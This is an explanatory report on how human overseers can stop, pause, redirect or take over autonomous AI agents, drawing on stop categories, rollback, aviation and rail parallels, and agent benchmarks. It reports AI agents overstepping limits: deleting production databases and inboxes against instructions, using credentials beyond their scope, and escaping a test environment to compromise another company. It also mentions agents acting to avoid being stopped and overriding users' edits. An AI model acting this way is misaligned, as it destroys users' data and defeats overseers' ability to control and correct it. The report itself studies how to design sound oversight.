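# Stopping or Steering: What Human Overseers of Autonomous AI Agents Should Be Able to Do

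## What can an overseer do to a running AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code, browsing websites, sending messages or changing database records. A task may take minutes or hours, and a person, called the overseer, can usually intervene while the agent works. The overseer may be the agent's user or someone else, such as an engineer on duty. Designers can give the overseer two kinds of power. Under stop-only oversight, the overseer can block an action or shut the agent down but cannot direct it to do something else. Under steering-capable oversight, the overseer can also give the agent a new direction or take over the work.

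In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on all changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count this case among 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model inside it. They say practitioners often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end and approving its every step, with too few controls in between.

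### The agent loop and its openings

Agents built on language models work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control then goes back to the user. Hundreds of tool calls can occur before that happens.

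The model acts on files and databases only by sending requests to the harness, which carries them out, so a human can intervene between the request and the action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes three common ways for the harness to involve a human. It can ask for approval before each consequential action. It can let the agent act, then show a person the result before the agent continues. Or it can let the agent run freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, triggers a request for human input.

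People can also approve a plan before the agent's loop starts, though *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a single tool call. The same review adds that if the agent has already taken an irreversible action before it asks, the overseer is only being notified and cannot control that action.

Suppose an agent is copying 10,000 customer records to a new database at 50 records a second, so the job takes 200 seconds. Partway through, it starts writing the wrong address against each name, corrupting 50 more records every second. The overseer's chances to intervene depend on how the agent has divided the work. If it copies 500 records per tool call, it makes a new call every ten seconds, and the overseer could refuse any of the 20. If it writes one script and runs it, the overseer can refuse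 only one call, before any records have been copied and before anything has gone wrong. During the 200 seconds the script runs, only a control that acts on the script itself will help.

### Six powers

A *veto* blocks one proposed action before the harness carries it out. The agent keeps running and may propose something else. A *halt* ends the run. A *pause* suspends the run and saves its state, mainly the prompt the agent has built up and its place in the task, so that the run can resume.

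In *redirection*, the overseer changes a running agent's goal, plan or constraints while the agent keeps working. The overseer of the copying job might tell the agent to read addresses from a different column and redo the last three batches. In a *takeover*, the human performs the actions directly, perhaps by running a corrected script. *Handback* returns control to the agent afterwards.

Real interfaces distinguish less finely between these controls. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and separated interruption, which covers both pausing and stopping, from takeover. They also raise the question of what happens to an action already in progress when the user interrupts. The system may abort at once or finish the current step, which in the copying job could produce up to 500 more bad records.

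*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" to mean the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. Reversal differs from the other three because it acts on the agent's surroundings. Stopping an agent doesn't repair the records it has already corrupted, and the Consensus makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for that repair. It also calls for developers to provide graduated intervention, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. Throttling the copying job from 50 records a second to five would give the overseer more time but would not correct the addresses.

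### Where stopping ends and steering begins

With a veto, a halt or a pause, the overseer can only subtract from what the agent would have done. Redirection and takeover let the overseer put something in its place. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, offer a way to measure the second ability, which they call steerability and contrast with a binary accept-or-reject role. They divide a run into segments with control points, moments such as a choice between two approaches. At a control point the user intervenes, and the agent continues along some path τ′. The measure compares this with τ_u, the path that the user's intervention was meant to produce:

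S = E[sim(τ′, τ_u)]

Here sim is a similarity score, and E averages it over control points and interventions. Under this definition, steering is a matter of degree. An agent can have a text box for corrections and still score close to zero because its behaviour hardly changes in response. A correction sent as a message has to be processed by the model, but a stopping mechanism need not depend on the model. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where they work regardless of how the model responds to them.

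Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by which of five roles the user has. They treat the role as a design decision, so a developer can choose any of the five for the same model with the same tools.

| User's role | What the user can do during the run | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent acts only on request | Human control throughout |
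| Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares the work, takes over at any time | Steering-capable |
| Consultant | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may have no way to take over | Steering-capable, by redirection only |
| Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and supplies missing items such as passwords | Mostly stop-only |
| Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Stop-only |

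The approver is "mostly" stop-only because the approver can also steer a little. In the framework's example, when the user rejects the agent's proposed format for a report, the agent offers other formats to choose from.

A veto with a written reason can also be either a stop or a redirection, depending on where the reason goes. If it goes into a compliance log, the overseer has only stopped an action. If the harness adds it to the prompt, it becomes part of the model's input for its next choice, and "refused, the addresses are in column F" works as an instruction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, recommends that tools let users distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out an entire approach. Ruling out an approach redirects the agent because it constrains the rest of the run. An agent that receives only a denial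 may try the same thing with another command.

As Bolin explains, Codex includes the earlier messages and tool calls when someone sends a new message in an existing conversation. An overseer who stops the agent and types a correction into the same conversation has therefore in effect paused and redirected it. An overseer who opens a new conversation has instead halted the agent and delegated the task again, because the new run has no record of the 6,000 customers already copied unless someone supplies it or the agent looks for it. The distinction is a little blurred, since Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

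The hardest case is a pause during which the human edits a file. The overseer has only pause and resume buttons, but correcting the file that maps old columns to new ones will change how the agent behaves when it resumes. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives a physical example. A driver sees that a self-parking car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, and stands between the car and the tree so that the car senses an obstacle and turns sooner. Correcting the mapping file also redirects the agent by changing what it encounters, while correcting the damaged records by hand is a takeover followed by a handback. Redirecting an agent this way is unreliable, though, because Codex keeps old tool outputs in the prompt. An agent that read the file before the pause has only the old text to work from until it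 reads the file again.

"Stop-only" therefore describes a whole deployment, including which files and messages the overseer can reach, so the buttons on the screen aren't enough to tell whether a deployment is stop-only.

Herrmann arranges interventions in six levels according to the mental effort, chiefly the planning, that each demands:

1. Interrupt the process and let it resume, as when parking stops until a group of children has passed.
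2. Take over detailed control for a while, or give a short command such as "slow down".
3. Temporarily change the data, thresholds or rules that the system uses.
4. Make such changes as an experiment, and watch the effect.
5. Make changes that apply to a future period or to future cases.
6. Influence several connected processes at once, with their side effects in mind.

Every item on the list is temporary, and the automated system takes the task back afterwards. For example, some truck drivers switch off an automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would restore it after a preset time. Herrmann uses this temporariness to distinguish intervention from permanent reconfiguration and from the emergency stop, so a halt in the sense used here falls outside the taxonomy. The ranking comes from psychological theory, not experiments,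 and it probably suits cars better than software agents. A driver can take the wheel with little thought, but nobody can copy 50 records a second by hand, and the rule that would fix the copying job may be one line of text.

### Who must act, and who starts

Agents also differ in when the overseer decides. Under *management by consent*, the system acts only after a human approves, while under *management by exception*, it acts unless a human objects. The terms come from aviation, and *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, uses them in this sense. Either arrangement can let the overseer only stop the agent or also steer it. An agent that asks before every batch may accept only yes or no, or it may let the overseer amend the batch first. An agent that proceeds unless someone objects may offer only a stop button, or also a way to send corrections. Requiring consent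 can slow the work. If the overseer of the copying job spent two seconds approving each record, a 200-second job would take more than five and a half hours.

Consent and exception are neighbouring rungs on the best-known scale of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised for remotely operated underwater vehicles. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint the condensed version that most later writers use:

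| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves (consent) |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts (exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
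| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

The condensed list leaves out an important qualification. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", and later researchers applied them to whole systems. An agent takes hundreds of such steps in a run, so it makes more sense to assign a level to each kind of tool call than to the agent as a whole. For example, one agent might read files at level 10 and delete them at level 5. *Externalization in LLM Agents* confirms that operators can set autonomy separately for each tool.

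Johnson and colleagues noticed another gap at level 6, where the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it" although the original table contains no stop function. The scale also has no level for redirection. From level 5 upwards, the human can at most accept or reject what the computer has chosen, so the scale clearly separates consent from exception but does not distinguish stopping an agent from steering it.

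The scale also assumes, as Johnson and colleagues point out, that the human starts the activity and then monitors it. With AI agents, either side can start an intervention. *Beyond Automation* (2026) followed penetration testers, who probe computer systems for weaknesses with the owner's permission, as they delegated that work to language models. Of 1,131 human interventions, 517 (45.7%) were proactive and 614 (54.3%) were reactive, meaning the person was responding to the model. Who starts the intervention does not determine what the human may do next, since a question from the agent can allow a yes or no, or an entirely new plan. But an agent can ask only about a problem it has detected. If the copying agent has not detected that the addresses are wrong, the overseer has to find the fault without its help.

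## What does stopping an agent achieve, and when is stopping itself harmful?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an agent work on her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own computers and control through messaging apps. Yue told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting emails from her inbox in bulk, and her messages telling it to stop had no effect.

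Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"*, reproduces Yue's explanation and the chat. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the conversation exceeded the amount of text the model could process at once, so OpenClaw condensed it and lost the instruction to wait. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing delete commands. Then she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her later message telling the agent that it had stopped only once she killed all the processes on the machine.

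### The path of a stop command

A typed message stops an agent only if the harness recognises it as a command. OpenClaw already had such a command, as readers told Yue, according to Tom's Hardware's *openclaw wipes inbox of meta ai alignment director*. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that a message previously had to consist entirely of "/stop" or one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt). None of Yue's messages did, so OpenClaw probably passed them to the model as ordinary text. The notes for version 2026.2.24, which came out within days, list new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026).

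A message still has to match a stop command exactly to end the run. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, "halt" ends the run, but by default any other message sent mid-run steers the agent the next time the harness queries the model. An overseer who types "stop deleting my email" redirects the agent without halting it.

The harness also has to establish who sent the command. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machinery, recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrator privileges. But strict authentication could keep a bystander from stopping an agent in an emergency. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child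 with no account.

Once the harness accepts the command, it stops querying the model, so the model cannot request new tool calls, but a call already under way may continue. In OpenClaw, a background process the agent has launched needs its own kill command, and the instructions tell the user to have the agent issue it. Some actions cannot be interrupted at all. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, part of the manual for a motor-control program, explains that a stop jumps ahead of all queued commands but has no effect on a motor already moving to a set position. In the copying job from the previous section, a halt could end the agent's run while a background script kept corrupting records.

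Agents can also start other agents. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" cancels a session's whole tree of active sub-agents, but one of the equivalent calls for programmers leaves them running unless it names a specific run. The software reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. If the program that hosts the agents restarts, recently interrupted sub-agents resume automatically, even if someone killed the process. This protects long jobs from crashes, but an overseer who did today what Yue did might see part of the work start again after a restart.

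Similarly, closing an agent's app may only postpone a scheduled task. Willison notes that Anthropic's agent Cowork skips a scheduled task if the computer is asleep or the app is closed, then runs it once the computer wakes or the app opens. Stopping an agent also cannot recall an email or a payment that has already left the system.

Cutting off access can stop activity in several of these places at once. Perez points out that revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection will work whatever the model produces, because the model acts only through the harness. Revoking a database key should stop the agent, its sub-agents and the background script together if they all use that key, but it may also stop them halfway through a change.

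### Cutting power, winding down and pausing

Machinery engineers faced this problem long before software agents existed. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and each has a fairly close counterpart in software.

| Stop category | In a machine | For an AI agent | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | Kill the processes or revoke access at once | Half-finished work stays half finished |
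| 1 | Controlled stop, then removal of power | Refuse new tool calls, complete or undo the current one, cancel sub-agents and scheduled jobs, then end the run | A known state, reached after a delay |
| 2 | Controlled stop with power kept | Pause the run and keep its prompt, files and access | An agent ready to resume, and still able to act |

Yue performed a category 0 stop, which suited the task. Each deletion was complete in itself, so stopping the agent at any point left the remaining emails in the inbox. But if an agent making a bank transfer has debited one account and not yet credited the other when its process ends, the money is missing from both.

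Databases guard against this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Changes become permanent only at a final step, the commit, and if the process stops before then, the database discards them. Suppose the copying agent wraps each batch of 500 records in a transaction, and the overseer stops it abruptly after 6,200 records. The database keeps the twelve completed batches, or 6,000 records, and discards the other 200. A *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the state of the work, lets the next run begin at record 6,001 without duplicating anything. With both in place, an abrupt stop leaves the new database in a known state.

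Transactions protect against incomplete work but not wrong work. If the addresses went wrong at record 4,001, four batches containing bad data have committed successfully. The overseer then needs a *rollback*, a return to an earlier checkpoint. That requires knowing when the error began and having a checkpoint from before it. A rollback also erases legitimate changes other people have made to those records since the checkpoint.

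Pausing an agent (category 2) preserves the most work and leaves the most risk. It suits a run that an overseer has questions about, but it is a poor choice if an attacker may control the agent, because the agent keeps its access. Pausing mid-transaction can also leave records locked, so other programs cannot update them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An incident on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, showed the limits of both halting and rollback. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential failed to match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found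 one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it also authorised deletions. The agent destroyed the live database with a single request.

The deletion took nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that Crane was at his computer as it happened, and that texts then began arriving because customers' systems were going down. Halting the agent at that point would have achieved nothing. Only a veto before the request could have saved the data, and Railway's API had no confirmation step that would have allowed one. The agent's standing instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not asked for, but they were text in a prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

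Rollback also failed at first. Railway kept its backups of the volume inside the volume, so the same request deleted them, and the newest other copy was three months old. Restoring it got customers working again, but without any reservations made in those three months. Crane spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The restored copy also didn't match systems that had not been rolled back. Stripe, the payment processor, kept billing recent customers who no longer had an account in the restored database. An agent that works across several companies' systems will often leave this kind of mismatch, because no single rollback covers them all.

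Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when he was angry and already in touch with lawyers, and he mainly blames his suppliers. Railway agrees with him on the central technical point. Abdelwahab, writing on the company's blog after it had recovered the data, confirms that a program's deletion request took effect immediately, with no way to undo it, while customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway now allows 48 hours for both routes. Abdelwahab includes a simplified version of the code, which calculates a future deletion time and marks the volume instead of erasing it.

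That change did more than a faster stop button could have, because it lengthened the *time to harm*, the time between the start of an error and irreversible damage, from nine seconds to two days. That is long enough for a person to notice and act. A system can delay outgoing email in the same way by holding it in an outbox, but delay works less well for a payment that has to arrive today.

### Escalators, plants, railways and agents

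The harm a stop can do depends on what the system is doing at the time, and Perez uses this to distinguish four kinds of interruption. The simplest is the *escalator*, where the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. An emergency stop can still throw riders off balance, so for routine halts operators use a "glide stop" that slows the steps over as much as 60 inches.

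A process plant holds material under heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators feared. Trained staff and automatic systems therefore shut it down in a set order. On a railway, a stopped train endangers the one behind it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Modern passenger alarms also take account of where a train stops. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

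Agentic AI can combine all these difficulties, and the system may also act to avoid being stopped, which a later section discusses. Control is also divided. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it did not know where the intrusion came from and had no control over the agents. OpenAI, which did control them, took four more days to trace the intrusion to them.

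A single agent can move between these categories during one job. While the copying agent is reading files, stopping it is as safe as stopping an escalator. When it is halfway through a change made without a transaction, it resembles an industrial plant, because an abrupt stop can leave the data partly changed. Once billing and delivery programs start reading the new database, the agent is part of a network, and whoever stops it has to warn the people who run those programs.

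Stopping a system can be dangerous when the system is keeping something else safe. Perez describes the Lac-Mégantic disaster of July 2013. An engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope in Quebec and set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and burned, killing forty-seven people. Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a system and its surroundings can be left without further harm. The train was not in a safe state when its engine was shut off, and an agent that manages cooling or server capacity may have to hand that work to something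 else before it can reach one.

### The switches on the 737 MAX

A stop can also take away the tool an operator needs for the repair. The Boeing 737 MAX carried software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by tilting its horizontal tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

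Pilots normally adjust the tail, or trim the aircraft, with electric switches on the control column. Two cutout switches disconnect the electric trim. Using them stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own trim switches, leaving only a wheel that the crew had to turn by hand. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew of the second aircraft used the cutout switches while flying fast with the nose already trimmed down. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the flight recorder registered electric trim again, which means the crew had restored power. Within seconds, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

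On earlier 737s, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic trim, so the pilots could still use their own powered trim. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both. The crew could stop the fault only by giving up the powered trim they could have used to correct what it had already done.

The software equivalent is a shared credential. If the copying agent and the engineer on duty log in to the database through the same account, revoking that account stops the corruption but also locks out the engineer, who would repair the records. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

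The grounding of the MAX was a better-designed stop. Perez recounts that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its order on March 13, 2019, days after the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. The order allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their next planned landing, which amounts to a category 1 stop for a whole fleet. The agency lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

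### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anything stops a harmful AI system in practice. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, a screening step that removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. For each of these, they recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by a procedure fixed beforehand and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

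Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Private organisations made 76, usually by withdrawing a product. Agencies and other executive bodies made 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34.

In 340 of the unstopped incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. Of those, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority to use existing technical means, and 126 lacked the technology. But missing technology was more common than missing authority in cases involving agentic systems (30 to five) and physical harms (51 to 13).

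These figures measure something broader than an overseer's halt. A court order against a face-recognition system counts as a stop, while a fatal crash followed by an investigation does not, because the harm was done before anyone could interrupt it. The PocketOS deletion would presumably fall into the second group. The database also collects things that went wrong, so a halt that prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it. The 80% is therefore not an estimate of how often halts fail. The evidence on software agents is also thin, because only six of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved them, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots.

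The coding adds its own uncertainty. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, which implies chance agreement of about 63% and 41%. These values are low partly because two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often agree by chance. Still, the feasibility judgments are clearly less reliable.

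The models were sometimes wrong even when they agreed. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and found that five needed correcting. The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. No agreement rate exists for it, and one coding rule shifted it toward missing authority by counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. A reader who thinks the real obstacle there is the difficulty of screening content would move many of the 506 cases to the technical side. The finding about agents and physical harms depends much less on that rule.

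### Why people leave a stop unused

Aviation has a well-documented parallel to the 340 unused stops. An approach to landing is unstable when, for instance, the aircraft is too fast or too high as it nears the runway. The pilot is then supposed to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. According to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they have the controls, the training and an explicit rule. The main reason is probably that most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so pilots' own experience leads them to doubt the rule.

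Operators also explain warnings away. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the equipment, and the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water. The cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. An agent may not trigger an alarm at all, because it can exceed its limits through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Automated monitoring can help. In one study that Perez describes, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred.

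People may also not think to press a stop button. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and some tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button beside him. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The faster response is encouraging, though it is only one comparison.

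An overseer also has reason to hesitate because a mistaken halt could lose the agent's work. Checkpoints reduce that loss, so an overseer who can resume from record 6,001 risks less by stopping the agent on a suspicion than one who would have to restart the whole job.

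## How are agents redirected or taken over mid-task, and how do people use these controls?

An overseer who spots a mistake may want to correct the agent without losing its completed work. For instance, the copying agent may have copied every name correctly but read the addresses from the wrong column. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to provide a way to redirect an agent mid-run without ending the whole workflow. Current products and research systems offer several ways to do this.

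### Messages, plans and permissions

The simplest way to redirect an agent is to type a message while it is working. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the message waits in a queue and reaches the model after the current tool calls finish, often within the same turn, which lasts from the user's request until the agent stops. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) contrasts this with interrupting the agent, which discards the rest of the turn and forces the agent to work some things out again. It also advises users to say in the message that the agent doesn't need to restart, because an ambiguous message can cause an agent to throw away completed work.

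Queued messages arrive late when tool calls are long. If the copying agent runs the whole job as one script, a correction reaches the model only after the script finishes, so the overseer has to interrupt instead.

A correction can also make part of the model's current computation obsolete. In an example from *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a coding agent's model is still processing the codebase when the user tells the agent to keep a program's interface and change only the code behind it. Output for the old plan should no longer reach the user, but the server can reuse the processed codebase for the new plan. The paper's rule is to revoke the old run's permission to affect anything and let the new run take over whatever state remains valid.

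Other systems let users change the plan. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps its plan on a task board and accepts messages as it works. When a message clarifies the request or changes the method, the agent updates the relevant entries, invalidates those that depended on them and notifies its sub-agents. When a message changes the objective or the deliverables, the software starts a new task and carries over any work that is still valid. The developers trained the model on constructed examples of such messages, including corrected facts, new deadlines and unrelated side questions.

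*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that users edit outcomes instead of steps. Its interface shows the value the user wants next to the value the application currently displays until a fresh observation shows that they match. For the copying job, the overseer would specify that every address must come from column F and could then see which records still differ. This lets the overseer tell whether the agent has carried out a correction or only received it.

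An overseer can also change the agent's permissions. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file write and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a looser setting, in which a classifier checks each tool call for potentially destructive actions before it runs. An overseer can switch between such settings to change how much the agent can do alone, or limit how it can do the task by withdrawing access to a resource such as a database table. The harness enforces the new limit, but the agent still has to find another way to finish the task.

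### Taking over and handing back

To take over from an agent, an overseer needs access to the place where it is working. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator worked in a virtual browser, and Feng and colleagues report that users could take control by hovering over it. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests agents in professional software, allows takeovers in two ways. A human expert watching the agent can take control if they see a critical error, a large deviation or a potentially irreversible action. The agent can also call a tool to ask for help, stating the reason and what it needs. In both cases, the expert acts in the software and the agent then continues from the changed state.

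A virtual browser gives the agent its own workspace, but on a user's computer, the agent and the user may need the same pointer and keyboard. *OpenGCUA* (2026) therefore requires an agent not to assume exclusive control of either, and to coordinate with the user before taking over the foreground window.

After a human hands back control, the agent has to notice what the human changed, discard the parts of its plan that no longer apply, and keep the progress that is still valid. An agent can do one of these and fail at another. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), which covers 12 models and 61 tasks, separately measures whether an agent takes up a new requirement and whether it preserves what already worked.

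*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can fail to discard old information. An agent was using a map website to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, an attraction elsewhere in the city, instead. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message and still report times for the old route, because it had not changed the "From" field on the page. In the successful run, it edited the field and recalculated the route before answering.

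### Corrections during web tasks

That example comes from InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues released in April 2026. It contains 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. The researchers had a language model rewrite each request in three ways, so that the user would later need to add a missing detail (addition), correct a mistake (revision) or withdraw an unnecessary constraint (retraction). They checked by hand that the agent would need the later message to reach the right answer.

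For each task, they first ran the agent on the initial request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed that run, inserted the user's message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. Their main measure is the share of tasks the agent completes within k actions of the message:

SR(k) = (1/N) Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

Here N is the number of tasks, τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needed after the message to complete task i, and the bracket equals 1 if τᵢ is at most k and 0 otherwise. For additions, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, reached about 50% within 10 actions and 55% within 30. The other models' curves also flattened after about 10 actions, so an agent that had not adapted by then seldom did so later.

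The task counts in the paper give these success rates for the strongest model and the weakest:

| Type of correction | Opus 4.5 without the message | Opus 4.5 with it | Mistral Large 3 without the message | Mistral Large 3 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

Retractions made the least difference, since an agent that obeys an unnecessary constraint can still reach the right answer. The larger gains for additions and revisions show that the agents used the messages. But the comparison doesn't show how much the interruption itself lowered the success rate, because no agent received the complete request at the start. Some of the tasks that Opus 4.5 failed after a correction may have been too hard for it even without the interruption.

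The same caution applies to repeated corrections. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 21% of tasks after one message and 42% after three, but each message supplied information the task required, so the increase is not evidence that interrupting more often helps. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three messages than with two. Zou and colleagues attribute this to later updates interfering with earlier ones, but the difference is only one task out of 165.

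Zou and colleagues also varied when the correction arrived. Opus 4.5 did better with late corrections, succeeding on 57% of tasks when the correction came four-fifths of the way through and 47% when it came one-fifth of the way through. Their conclusion that smaller models show the reverse pattern rests on doubtful evidence. At three of the four timings, the published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website, which looks like a copying error.

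### Newer models and changed files

The models tested in InterruptBench date from late 2025. Later work tests stronger models, mostly on code, and changes the agent's files or tools as well as its instructions. Testing file changes matters because people often edit files alongside an agent. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of the coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026) include changes by the user.

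Tan and colleagues tested how nine models responded when a simulated user made a mistaken edit to code the models were repairing. The edits averaged seven lines and conflicted with the task, so even a correct repair would fail its tests if the edit remained. The software inserted the edit when the agent reached that part of the code, up to three times, and told the agent that the user had made a change. The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while the weakest model lost 16.5 points. But on 25 longer tasks, Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT-5.5 lost 8.

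Average success among seven models barely changed when the simulated user made helpful edits, so the interruption itself was not the main problem. Telling the agent about a mistaken edit did not reliably help, and three of the four models compared did slightly worse with a message than without one. In 63% of failures on tasks that a model had previously solved, the conflicting code was still in place at the end.

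This test rewards an agent for overruling its user. GPT-5.5 removed or replaced the user's final edit in 90% of a sample of runs. That is right when the edit contradicts the written task, but it would be wrong if the edit were the overseer's correction, such as a repaired file that maps old database columns to new ones. An agent could handle both cases by asking which instruction to follow, and Tan and colleagues suggest training agents to do this.

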